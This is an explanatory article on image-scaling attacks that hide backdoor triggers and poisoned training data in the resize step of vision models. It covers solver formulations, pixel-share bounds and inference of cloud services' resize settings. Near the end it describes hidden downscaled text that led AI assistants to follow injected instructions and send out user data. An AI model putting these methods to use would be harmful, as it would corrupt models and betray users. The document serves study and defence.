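# Backdoor and poisoning attacks hidden by image scaling

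## Poisoned training images, backdoors and the resize step

An image-scaling attack alters an image file so that it shows different content when resized to a particular size. Most vision models receive only resized images, so a person inspecting the file can see a different picture from the one the model learns from. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used this difference to hide poisoning, which is changing training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. They describe their work as the first to analyze image-scaling attacks and poisoning together.

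### From file to prediction

When software prepares a 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photograph of a dog for a model, it first decodes the compressed file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255. It then shrinks the grid, because most models accept only one input size. VGG19 and ResNet, two well-known object recognition networks, take 224 by 224 pixels, and InceptionV3 takes 299 by 299.

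The details vary from model to model. PyTorch is a widely used software framework for machine learning, and the documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50* model gives the current default steps for one version of ResNet:

1. Resize the image to 232 pixels on its shorter side with bilinear interpolation, a method that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of nearby old ones.
2. Cut out the central 224 by 224 pixels.
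3. Rescale the colour values to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Normalise them: subtract a fixed average for each colour and divide by a fixed spread.

A red value of 128, for example, becomes 0.502 after the third step and about 0.074 after the fourth. The photograph had a million pixels, but the model receives about 50,000, each with three color values, for a total of 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 × 3). It returns a score for each of 1,000 categories, and the category with the highest score is the prediction.

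An older set of weights for the same network calls for resizing images to 256 pixels, not 232. PyTorch warns that there is no standard procedure, that the right one depends on how the developers trained the model, and that a mismatch can lower accuracy or produce wrong outputs.

### Poisoning, backdoors and clean labels

Training images go through a similar path. Each carries a label, such as "dog", and training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an attack that inserts or modifies some of these training samples. For example, an attacker might add several copies of one dog photograph with the label "cat". The model learns the wrong answer for that photograph but still classifies other dogs correctly. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*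 (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) uses the term more narrowly, describing conventional poisoning as an attack that lowers a model's overall accuracy, which the owner is likely to notice.

A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier might read stop signs correctly but report a speed limit when a yellow sticky note, the trigger, is on the sign. Gao and colleagues point out that accuracy on ordinary test images does not reveal such a backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger.

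In clean-label poisoning, every altered training image keeps a label that looks correct to a reviewer. The attacker might blend a faint image of one particular dog into pictures of cats and leave the label "cat" unchanged. If the attack works, the trained model classifies that dog as a cat. NIST calls this a realistic threat model, since an attacker can often supply examples but cannot control how other people label them. Backdoor attacks can also be clean-label. The attacker adds a trigger to the images without changing their labels, but typically needs more poisoned samples as a result.

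### BadNets and Poison Frogs

Quiring and Rieck tested their idea on two older methods. The first comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker copies some training images, stamps a small pattern on each copy, and changes its label to the class the attacker wants the model to output. During training, the model learns to associate the pattern with that class.

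Gu and colleagues began with handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that carried it. They then poisoned a detector for US traffic signs with three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The detector reported between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, depending on the trigger. Its average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. With the bomb trigger, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer might have noticed by checking each class separately. The researchers also put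 a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, developed the second method. Here the attacker wants the model to misread one specific test image, t, and does not alter that image at all. There is no trigger, so under the definition above this is poisoning but not a backdoor. The attacker starts from an ordinary image b of another class and searches for a poison image x that makes the following sum as small as possible:

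‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + w · ‖x − b‖²

The function f gives the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, which summarise the features it has extracted from an image. A small first term means the poison's activations resemble those of t, and a small second term means the poison still looks like b to a person. The weight w sets the balance between the two terms. Because the poison looks like b, a labeller gives it b's label, and training on it tends to make the network put t in the same class. The attacker must know the network and its parameters to run this search, but doesn't need to know the rest of the training data.

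The results depended heavily on how much of the network the victim retrained. When the victim retrained only the last layer, one poison image was enough in all 1,099 trials on a dog-versus-fish task. Shafahi and colleagues caution that this rate is not generally attainable, because the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training images to fit. When the victim retrained every layer, one poison image failed, and the attack needed about 50. Each had the chosen test image laid over it at an opacity of up to 30%, and the attack succeeded about 60% of the time on a bird-versus-dog task.

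Quiring and Rieck kept the overlay but omitted the search. Each pixel of the altered picture is 0.3 times the dog's pixel plus 0.7 times the cat's, so a dog value of 200 and a cat value of 100 give 130. Because this calculation doesn't involve the network, an attacker needs far less knowledge for the simplified version than for the original.

### What a reviewer can see

Both methods leave visible traces. A BadNets training image has a patch and a wrong label, and an overlay can leave a faint image of the dog on the cat. Quiring and Rieck consider this a major drawback of most poisoning attacks, because someone who audits the images can uncover the manipulation.

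It is less certain how often a person would do so. Shafahi and colleagues judged a 30% overlay often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. They thought an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly still call the frog a frog at 30%, but they found a 50% overlay noticeable. They also thought an auditor would probably not flag the poisons without knowing the chosen test image or seeing the poisons side by side. Quiring and Rieck call the manipulation in the standard version of the attack slight but still noticeable. These are the researchers' impressions of their own examples, not measured detection rates. Hiding the change therefore helps the attacker only if someone inspects the dataset, and how much it helps depends on how carefully they look.

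The resize step can hide a poisoned image because many scaling methods use only a small share of the original pixels. An attacker who edits just those pixels can control the small image while barely changing the large one. The source image is what the attacker wants the reviewer to see, the target image is what the attacker wants the model to receive, and the attack image is the manipulated file that looks like the source at full size and becomes the target when scaled down. For the overlay, the source is a clean picture of a cat and the target is a small version with the dog blended in. For BadNets, the source is the clean picture and the target is a small version with the patch.

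Resizing does not change the label, though. A stop sign with a trigger hidden this way is still labeled "speed limit", so a reviewer who compares images with labels can catch it without noticing the trigger. In clean-label attacks, the labels match what the images show, so Quiring and Rieck expect these attacks to benefit more from hiding their changes through image scaling.

### Two threat models

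A threat model states what an attacker controls and what the attacker knows. Quiring and Rieck set out two.

**The outside trainer.** A company without the skills or computing power to train a large network outsources training to a provider. In the version Gu and colleagues describe, the customer specifies the network's architecture, tests the returned model on images the provider has never had, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A backdoored model can pass this test. The provider may alter the data or the model at will, so it has no need to disguise the training images. The risk of exposure comes later, when someone uses the backdoor, because an operator who finds a black square in the corner of a submitted image has good reason to suspect the model. The attacker therefore manipulates the submitted image so that it looks clean at full size and the trigger appears only after the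 customer's own software shrinks it.

**An insider or data supplier** can change only the training data. The people who train the model are honest, and they or their colleagues may look through the images first, so the attacker has to disguise the training images. Once the model is trained, the attack may not need any manipulated files. For a backdoor, a person can put a physical sticker on a road sign, and the camera records the trigger in plain view. This does require some way to present the trigger to the finished system, which NIST lists as a separate capability from control over the training data. With the overlay method, the chosen dog photograph only has to reach the system, and it needs no alteration.

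Quiring and Rieck were mainly concerned with insiders, but outsiders now supply huge numbers of training images. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes vision models built on more than 10 billion image-text pairs from public Facebook and Instagram posts. For *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026), the developers selected about 161 million images from 2 billion in public datasets and web collections. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examines 194 publicly available models and the 24 datasets behind them, including Google's WebLI, which contains 10 billion image-text pairs crawled from the web. These examples don't establish what share of training images comes from outsiders across the industry. A field-wide audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), found that web-crawled, synthetic and social-media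 material had overtaken all other sources since 2019, but it did not include still images.

An outsider can easily get images into such a collection. Shafahi and colleagues suggested leaving poisoned images online until a data-collection bot picks them up. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) observes that the content of an external source can also change without notice to the teams that use it. Developers do filter what they collect, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) lists filters for mismatched captions, watermarks, and sexual or toxic content, but none of these is designed to find pixels arranged to exploit the resize step. People cannot review every image at this scale, since one person looking at one image a second would need more than 300 years for 10 billion. The disguise is therefore likely to matter most for smaller collections that people do check, such as the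 images a company gathers to adapt an existing model to its own task.

In both threat models the attacker must know the resize method and the size to which it shrinks the image. The scaling attack itself requires no knowledge of the model's weights. An outside trainer knows both settings from training the model, and an insider can look them up. The outside trainer's customer could switch to another resize method, but PyTorch's warning about mismatched preprocessing is a reason not to do so casually.

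An external supplier has to infer the resize settings. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) argue in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* that this might not be difficult, because developers often reuse public models, a handful of software libraries do most of the resizing, and each library offers a limited number of settings. An attacker can also deduce the settings by sending test images to a running system and observing its outputs. This last method doesn't work on a model that nobody has trained yet. The settings that PyTorch publishes are for prediction, and a training run may resize or crop its images differently, so a supplier who relies on them is partly guessing.

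The attack image must also match the output size of the resize step, which is not always the model's input size. In the ResNet-50 steps above, the resize produces 232 pixels and the crop then removes four from each edge, leaving 224. An attack image built for 224 would fail, so anyone who assesses such a pipeline should record the resize step's output size.

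## How a resize step can turn one image into another

Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest way to shrink an image, copies some of the original pixels and discards the rest. An attacker therefore needs to edit only the copied pixels to control the smaller image.

### A row of 12 pixels

Suppose software shrinks a row of 12 grey pixels to 3. Each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The scaling ratio, β, is the original length divided by the resized length, here 12 / 3 = 4. The software therefore copies every fourth pixel. If it starts with the first, it copies pixels 1, 5 and 9.

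| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source row | 200 | 201 | 199 | 202 | 198 | 200 | 203 | 201 | 199 | 202 | 200 | 198 |
| Attack row | **40** | 201 | 199 | 202 | **120** | 200 | 203 | 201 | **90** | 202 | 200 | 198 |

The source row shrinks to 200, 198 and 199, all light grey. The attack row shrinks to 40, 120 and 90, but the attacker could have picked any three values. The other nine pixels are identical in both rows and do not affect the result.

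An attack prepared for one program can fail on another because programs start sampling at different pixels. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) compared the sampling formulas in three common libraries. In the versions they examined, TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework, would start at the first pixel, as in the example above. Pillow, a Python image library, would start at the third and copy pixels 3, 7 and 11. It would shrink the attack row to 199, 203 and 200, leaving out the dark values.

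In a full image, the software skips rows as well as columns. Shrinking 12 by 12 pixels to 3 by 3 uses 9 of 144 pixels, or one in 16, versus one in four for the single row. Shrinking 1,792 by 1,792 pixels to 224 by 224, a ratio of 8, uses 50,176 of about 3.2 million, or one in 64. Seven untouched pixels separate each edited pixel from the next in its row or column, so at normal viewing size the edits look like fine speckle, if they are visible at all.

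### The attacker's problem

Most scaling methods blend several pixels instead of copying one, and nobody could work out by hand the thousands of edits that a real photograph needs. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, therefore wrote the attack as an optimisation problem that a computer can solve. With S for the source image, T for the target image and Δ for the change the attacker makes to S, the problem is:

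minimise ‖Δ‖²

subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε, with every pixel of S + Δ between 0 and 255

The attack image is S + Δ, and ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes at each pixel. The symbol ‖·‖∞ means the largest difference at any single pixel, so ε is the most that any pixel of the resized image may differ from its target value. Xiao and colleagues allowed 1% of the maximum value, or 2.55 levels. In the row above, that tolerance would let the attacker stop at 42, 122 and 92. Quiring and colleagues started with a tolerance of 1 and raised it to as much as 50 when the solver found no solution, because a single row or column sometimes needed a larger tolerance.

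The tolerance keeps the resized image close to T, and a small Δ keeps the full-size file looking like S. If the file did not have to look like S, the attacker could just submit an enlarged copy of T. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255 because an image file cannot store values outside that range, which limits how much each pixel can change the output. If a pixel contributes only a quarter of an output pixel, changing it by 200 levels changes the output by 50, and the attacker has to get the rest of the change from other pixels that contribute to the same output pixel.

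Usually, many large images shrink to the same small one, and the attacker wants the one closest to S. In a weaker form of the attack, which Xiao and colleagues also describe, only T is given and the full-size image may show anything, even nonsense. This form is of little use against a reviewer, who would notice a meaningless picture.

The sum of squares only approximates how noticeable a change is. It counts a change of 50 levels in a clear sky the same as one in dense foliage, although a viewer is more likely to spot the one in the sky. A solver can therefore find the smallest possible Δ and still produce an image that looks tampered with.

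### Solving it by rows and columns

For a colour image of 1,792 by 1,792 pixels, the problem has about 3.2 million unknowns in each of three colour channels. It is still manageable because resizing is a linear operation: each output pixel is a weighted sum of source pixels, and the weights depend on the scaling method and the two image sizes but not on the picture. The common libraries shrink an image horizontally and then vertically, which gives a product of three matrices:

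scale(X) = L · X · R

Here X is the image as a grid of numbers, R combines its columns into fewer columns, and L combines its rows into fewer rows. For the 12-pixel row, R has 12 rows and 3 columns. It has a 1 in row 1 of the first column, row 5 of the second and row 9 of the third, and zeros everywhere else. For methods that blend pixels, each column has fractions instead of a single 1. For example, when Pillow's bilinear method shrinks four pixels to two, the first output pixel is 3/7 of the first source pixel plus 3/7 of the second plus 1/7 of the third.

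With fixed weights, the conditions on the output are linear inequalities and the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares. This is a quadratic programming problem, which standard software can solve. The problem is also convex, so a solution that no small adjustment can improve is the best one overall. A search through a neural network, such as the one in Poison Frogs, has no such guarantee.

The order of the two resize steps lets the attacker split the work into small pieces, which Xiao and colleagues solved in reverse:

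1. Shrink the source horizontally only, which gives an image 1,792 pixels high and 224 wide.
2. Alter this narrow image one column at a time, until the vertical resize turns it into T.
3. Return to the full-size source and alter it one row at a time, until the horizontal resize turns it into the altered narrow image.

In this example, each colour channel requires solving 224 column problems and 1,792 row problems, each with 1,792 unknowns. Solving many small problems takes much less computation than solving one enormous one, because the effort grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns. Xiao and colleagues accepted a slight loss of precision in exchange for this saving.

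They also found that an attacker can obtain L and R without reading a library's source code. They resized a black test image with a white diagonal line and read the weights off the result. Rounding to whole numbers made the weights slightly inexact, but the error was too small to matter in their experiments. The same weights work for any other picture of the same size.

### Sampling with too narrow a kernel

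Xiao and colleagues showed that the attack worked on several scaling methods, and Quiring and colleagues then looked for a weakness that those methods share. They described resizing in terms of a kernel, the set of weights the software applies to source pixels to compute one output pixel. The kernel width, σ, is the number of neighbouring source pixels the kernel combines along one axis. Nearest-neighbour scaling has a width of 1, and basic bilinear scaling has a width of 2.

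To compute the next output pixel, the software moves the kernel along by β pixels. If β is larger than the kernel's width σ, the kernel skips some pixels, which never affect the output. Quiring and colleagues illustrate this with a row of nine pixels reduced to two by a bilinear kernel. The first output pixel is the average of source pixels 3 and 4, and the second is a copy of source pixel 7. The other six pixels could have any value without changing the output.

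According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples can represent a signal faithfully only if they are taken at a rate at least twice the signal's highest frequency. For an image, this means taking at least two samples for each repeat of its finest pattern. With fewer, two different patterns can produce identical samples, and the resized image may show something that was not in the original. This effect is called aliasing.

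A resize step can turn one image into another even without an attacker. A row of 12 pixels that alternate between black and white, starting with black, looks mid-grey from a distance. The pattern repeats every two pixels, so a faithful record needs a sample at every pixel. Software that shrinks the row to three pixels by copying pixels 1, 5 and 9 copies only black ones, so the resized row is solid black.

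The usual remedy is to blur the image before sampling it, which removes patterns too fine for the small version. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (2026), a paper on protecting photographs from AI editing tools, models resizing as an antialiasing filter followed by sampling at regular intervals. The scaling method's kernel does the blurring, and it must widen as the scaling ratio grows. A kernel two pixels wide covers every pixel in a row at a ratio of 2, but only one pixel in four at a ratio of 8.

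Quiring and colleagues identified this combination of wide steps and a narrow kernel as the root cause of image-scaling attacks, and found it in several widely used libraries. They call the attack "targeted aliasing". The attacker adds a fine pattern to the source image, spaced to match the samples, so that the samples contain the target image. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) similarly treats the hidden images as artefacts of the rescaling step. The explanation applies to any scaling method, including those not yet attacked, because it depends only on which pixels receive substantial weight.

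### How many pixels the attacker must control

The explanation also gives a limit on the share of source pixels, r, that affect the resized image:

r ≤ (σh · σv) / (βh · βv)

The letters h and v stand for horizontal and vertical. Nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 8 in both directions gives (1 × 1) / (8 × 8) = 1/64, or 1.6%. Bilinear scaling at the same ratio gives (2 × 2) / (8 × 8) = 4/64, or 6.25%. At a ratio of 4, the bilinear share rises to 4/16, or 25%. If the formula gives more than 1, the kernel positions overlap and the true share cannot exceed 100%.

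The attacker rarely controls the kernel width but can often choose the size of the file. Doubling both sides of the source image cuts the share of its pixels that the resize reads to a quarter. Ordinary photographs can also have large ratios of source to output size. A 12-megapixel photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels has ratios of about 17.9 and 13.4 when software shrinks it to 224 by 224. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* gives a lower range of 1.7 to 7.1 for a 12-megapixel photograph in AI image editors, which work at higher resolution.

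The share of pixels used can be smaller than the formula gives. At some ratios the centre of the kernel falls exactly on a source pixel, and the weights of the neighbouring pixels drop to zero. Bilinear scaling then behaves like nearest-neighbour scaling. Quiring and colleagues found this in OpenCV, an open-source computer vision library, at every odd whole-number ratio, and in TensorFlow at every whole-number ratio. At a ratio of 8, TensorFlow's bilinear method therefore used 1.6% of the pixels instead of 6.25%. An attacker can resize the source image beforehand to reach such a ratio. According to the 2023 detection paper by Quiring and colleagues, the attacker may then not need to know which scaling method the victim uses.

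As the share grows, the attack becomes harder to hide. Quiring and colleagues demonstrated this by hiding a picture of a cat under different settings:

- With a kernel width of 1, the cat was invisible at a ratio of 4. At 1.3, where the formula gives 59%, the file was a mixture of both pictures, and at 1 the attack failed completely.
- With the ratio held at 4, widening the kernel from 1 to 2 made the cat visible. At a width of 4 the attacker had to change every pixel.

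With a wider kernel, an attacker has to change more of the source image to control each output pixel. Suppose the attacker wants to darken an output pixel by 100 levels. With nearest-neighbour scaling, one source pixel has to change by 100. If the output is instead the plain average of four source pixels, changing only one of them would take an impossible 400 levels, and the smallest overall change darkens all four by 100. Area scaling is the extreme case because it averages every pixel in the block.

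The effect on the whole image can be estimated with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two images match:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared difference)

The result is in decibels (dB), and a higher value means a closer match. Quiring and colleagues consider values above 25 dB a strong match and count an attack as failed if the value is below 15 dB. The table applies the formula to a simple case in which the sampled pixels have equal weight and each changes by 100 levels.

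| Scaling method | Ratio β | Largest share of pixels | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour (σ = 1) | 8 | 1.6% | 26.2 dB |
| Nearest-neighbour (σ = 1) | 4 | 6.25% | 20.2 dB |
| Bilinear (σ = 2) | 8 | 6.25% | 20.2 dB |
| Bilinear (σ = 2) | 4 | 25% | 14.2 dB |

These values were calculated for an idealised image, not measured. They agree with the cat example, where the hidden picture appeared at a ratio of 4 and a kernel width of 2.

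The choice of images also affects how visible the changes are. Hiding a black target in a white source requires changing each sampled pixel by 255 levels, which lowers the PSNR to 18.1 dB even when only 1.6% of pixels are sampled. Xiao and colleagues warn that people would notice dark dots on the white background. An attacker who can choose the source will pick one with similar brightness to the target.

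### Tests on frameworks and cloud services

Before the 2019 paper, *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) set out three conditions for a downscaling attack: the crafted image must shrink to the target, look meaningful to a person, and differ in meaning from the target. Xiao and colleagues contributed the automatic method described above and tested it widely.

The researchers first wrote a small program for each of three neural network frameworks, Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Each program used GoogleNet, an object recognition network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. They hid an image of a wolf in a 672 by 224 pixel picture of a sheep. The attack succeeded against nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling, which included the default method in all three frameworks. Bicubic scaling is a smoother method that usually has a kernel width of 4. The researchers did not confirm the attack on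 area scaling or on Lanczos, another smooth method, and cautioned that a failure of their automatic method would not prove a scaling method safe.

The image size made this test easier than it looks, because the scaling ratios were 3 and 1. At those ratios, both odd whole numbers, OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods give the same output as nearest-neighbour scaling. The test shows that the default settings were open to attack, but it gives little evidence of how well an attack hides at other sizes.

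The cloud tests were harder because the researchers did not know how the services resized images. They tested image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, and allowed for 100 possible input sizes and six scaling methods, or 600 combinations. Each test image contained four hidden animals, each of which would appear under only one combination. The researchers could therefore tell from the service's answer whether it used one of those four combinations, and 150 test images were enough to cover all 600. The search took a few minutes at most.

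| Service | Inferred size | Inferred method (all OpenCV) | Answer for a wolf hidden in a sheep picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 227 × 227 | Bilinear | Tag "wolf", confidence 0.98 |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | Bicubic | "Grey Wolf", 0.94 |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | Bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 49%; "White Wolf", 30% |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | Bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 88% |

For a larger test, Xiao and colleagues collected 935 pictures from 17 categories, none of them sheep or similar animals, cropped them to 800 by 600 pixels, and hid the same picture of a sheep in each. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the top answer for every image. Azure returned the tag "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the images. When the researchers reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began work on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible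 solutions.

These figures measure how often the services gave the wrong answer. Xiao and colleagues did not test how often people would have noticed the hidden sheep. Shrinking 800 by 600 pixels to the inferred sizes gives ratios of only 2.3 to 3.6, which suggests that many people would have noticed. At Aliyun's and Tencent's settings, the formula allows up to 42% of the pixels to affect the result. At Baidu's, the bicubic kernel is wider than the ratio in both directions, so it skips no pixels. In the viewer study by Quiring and colleagues, by comparison, most attack images against OpenCV and TensorFlow escaped notice once the ratio exceeded 5.

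Other steps before the resize can also spoil an attack. Xiao and colleagues list cropping, blurring, sharpening, rotation and colour conversion, and note that an attacker who knows the exact operation can often compensate for it. Mirroring may have no effect. Cropping particularly hinders poisoning because some training programs crop a different random region from each image before resizing it. The attacker cannot know the region in advance, and most crops would cause the resize to sample pixels other than the edited ones.

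Resizing was still a weak point in commercial products six years later. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes attacks on AI assistants that read images, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, its Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant. The researchers hid instructions in images as text that appeared only after downscaling. On some systems, including the Gemini tool, the assistant followed the instructions and sent out the user's data. The mechanism was the same as in the wolf example, with a page of text as the target image.

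A newer attack has a similar effect but doesn't rely on edits to a few sampled pixels, so the formula for r doesn't measure a system's exposure to it. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to create pictures in which a written instruction is unreadable at 512 by 512 pixels but becomes readable after heavy downscaling. On 300 test cases, the attack succeeded 58.75% of the time on average across four commercial models that process images and text.

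### The difference from adversarial examples

In an image-scaling attack, a person sees a sheep in the full-size image, but the resize step turns it into a picture of a wolf before the model runs. The model then correctly classifies the picture it receives as a wolf. People sometimes confuse these attacks with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a model give the wrong answer. An adversarial image of a sheep still looks like a sheep when it reaches the model, and the model misclassifies it.

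An adversarial example exploits what a model has learned, so its success depends on the model. In a scaling attack, the same file works on any model whose input goes through the same resize step. Quiring and colleagues point out that the attack would succeed even against a network that resisted every adversarial example, so training a more robust model does not remove the weakness.

An image-scaling attack, unlike an adversarial example, depends on the resize step, so it cannot work when the image already has the right size. Where that step is vulnerable, the attacker has far more freedom than with an adversarial example, because the target can be any picture of the right size, including an ordinary photograph with a small trigger in one corner.

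## Hiding a backdoor trigger

An attacker who hides a trigger wants the backdoor to work as well as it would with a visible trigger. Quiring and Rieck tested whether it does by running the same BadNets backdoor with and without an image-scaling attack.

### The 2020 experiment

Quiring and Rieck used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, with 40,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation. The network, a design that security researchers often use, takes images of exactly that size, so the images did not need shrinking. Quiring and Rieck therefore enlarged every image to 256 by 256 pixels, a ratio of 8. They based this on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose images are considerably bigger than the inputs of popular models.

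They enlarged the images with OpenCV's Lanczos method and shrank them with TensorFlow's default, bilinear scaling, which uses only one pixel in 64 at this ratio. These conditions make a trigger easier to hide.

The trigger was a filled black square in the lower-left corner. The researchers repeated the experiment with each of the ten classes as the target and averaged the results. They measured how often test images with the trigger were classified as the target class, leaving out images that already belonged to it. They also measured accuracy on unmodified test images.

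The attack succeeded almost every time when 5% of the training images (2,000 files) were altered. Accuracy on unmodified images did not change considerably. Quiring and Rieck call the number of altered images relatively high and attribute it to their simple trigger, which they had not adapted to the network.

### Hiding the trigger only at test time

This variant suits an attacker who trains the model for someone else. The training images carry a visible black square, and the attacker disguises only the images submitted to the finished model.

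Hiding the trigger did not lower the success rate, because Quiring and Rieck allowed a tolerance of only one level out of 255. The network therefore receives practically the same image whether the trigger is hidden or visible.

The attacker needs a new manipulated file for every use of the backdoor, and each file must match the resize step. If the operator switches to a safer resize method, these files stop working, but the backdoor stays in the model and a visible black square would still activate it.

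### Hiding the trigger in the training images too

Quiring and Rieck applied the scaling attack to both the training and test images to cover the case of an insider or data supplier. The success rate and the visibility of the trigger were the same as when they disguised only the test images.

The attacker depends on two resize steps, one in training and one in the finished system. If the training program uses a different method or output size than the attacker expected, the model may receive mislabelled pictures with no square in them. The model then has no trigger to learn, and the attacker has only added wrong labels to the dataset.

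### Showing the trigger openly after training

An attacker can also hide the trigger in the training images and later show it openly, for example as a sticker on a road sign. Such a sticker survives any resize method that keeps it large enough to recognise. Quiring and Rieck describe this variant but do not test it with physical objects.

Reif (2024) studied image-scaling attacks on traffic sign classification in *The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification*, a report from the German Aerospace Center. The dataset was a public collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, expanded to 108,828 training images with rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies. Reif enlarged the images to 800 by 800 pixels, and the training program shrank them to 64 by 64 with Pillow's nearest-neighbour method. This reduced each side by a factor of 12.5, so the resize step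 used only about 0.6% of the pixels.

The trigger was a yellow rectangle or ellipse. Its size, shade and position varied between images to prepare the model for real stickers seen from different angles and in different light. Reif changed the labels of the poisoned images to "speed limit 100 km/h". With 5% of the data poisoned, the model assigned 99.03% of test images with a yellow patch to that class. An unpoisoned model did so for only 3.31% of them, roughly the share of 100 km/h signs in the test set. On clean signs, the poisoned model's accuracy was 97.08%, compared with 97.14% for the unpoisoned model.

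Reif then put real stickers on traffic signs and photographed them. One model located the sign in each photograph, and the poisoned model classified it. The poisoned model classified signs with a yellow sticker as 100 km/h limits but still classified signs with pink or green stickers correctly. Reif shows example photographs but gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work on physical signs but not how reliably.

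Reif also did not train a comparison model on the same triggers left visible, whereas Quiring and Rieck did. This omission matters little for nearest-neighbour scaling, which copies the edited pixels exactly. Reif hid two other kinds of trigger, each in 10% of the training data. A faint picture laid over the whole image succeeded 99.81% of the time, and a slight warping of the image succeeded 96.09% of the time.

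### What remains visible

A black square is hard to hide because it concentrates a large change in a small area. Quiring and Rieck report "rather unusual noise" where the square sits, which they consider hard to spot in a quick check but not in a closer one. They did not test this with independent viewers.

A calculation shows why the noise stands out. Suppose the square covers 4 by 4 pixels of the small image, over a light area with a pixel value of 200. In the 256 by 256 file, the attacker has to turn 16 isolated pixels black within an area of 32 by 32. The comparison with the original picture then depends on how much of the file it includes:

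| Area compared with the original | Background value | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 200 | 38.2 dB |
| 32 by 32 area around the trigger | 200 | 20.2 dB |
| 32 by 32 area around the trigger | 60 | 30.6 dB |

The match looks excellent when averaged over the whole file, but in the corner with the trigger it falls well below the 25 dB that Quiring and colleagues consider strong. An attacker can improve the match there by choosing pictures that are already dark in that corner, as the last row shows. Averaging also helps a small trigger escape detectors that compare whole images.

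A reviewer should therefore open files at full size and look closely at plain, light areas for regularly spaced dots. Small previews help little because the preview software also shrinks the image and may drop the edited pixels. Reif, Stolz and colleagues likewise say in *The Image Scaling Attack*, a later workshop version of the traffic-sign study, that the disguise holds only if the image is not displayed too large.

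### The wrong label remains

Scaling hides the black square, but the wrong label that BadNets requires remains visible. A training file might look like a clean photograph of a truck but carry the label "bird".

Such labeling errors would be hard to miss at the poisoning rate in the 2020 experiment. If all 2,000 altered images came from other classes, a reviewer who compared 20 randomly chosen images with their labels would have a 64% chance of finding at least one mislabeled image. With 100 images, the chance would be over 99%. Sorting the files by label would make the errors even more obvious. Each class has about 4,000 images of its own, so if 2,000 were added from other classes, a third of the images in the target class would be mislabeled.

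These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every wrong label. Many reviewers would notice a truck among birds, but fewer would notice a 100 km/h sign among 120 km/h signs when working quickly. The reviewer may also attribute a few wrong labels to careless annotation. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number, because annotators tend to mix up classes that look alike by accident, whereas the attacker in this experiment moved images of unrelated things into a single class.

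Discarding the mislabelled files removes the poison even if nobody finds the trigger. Correcting their labels should also help, because training on correctly labelled images that contain the square makes the model less likely to link it to the target class. Reif points out that repairing only the resize step removes the trigger but leaves the changed labels, which can still harm the model.

### Hiding the whole picture

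An attacker can avoid the wrong label by hiding a whole picture instead of only the trigger. In their 2023 detection paper, Quiring and colleagues call this a global modification, meaning a change to the whole resized image. The experiments above with a black square or a yellow patch used what they call local modification, which changes only a small region. With global modification, the file can show a picture that fits the label at full size and shrink to a different picture that carries the trigger.

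*Decamouflage* (2020), a paper on detecting scaling attacks, gives an example from face recognition. The attacker adds black-framed glasses to photographs of Alice and Bob and hides these pictures inside photographs of an administrator. Every file shows the administrator and is labeled with the administrator's name. Resizing reveals the hidden pictures, so the model trains on Alice and Bob in black-framed glasses, labeled as the administrator. It learns to associate the glasses with the administrator, and anyone who wears them may later pass as the administrator.

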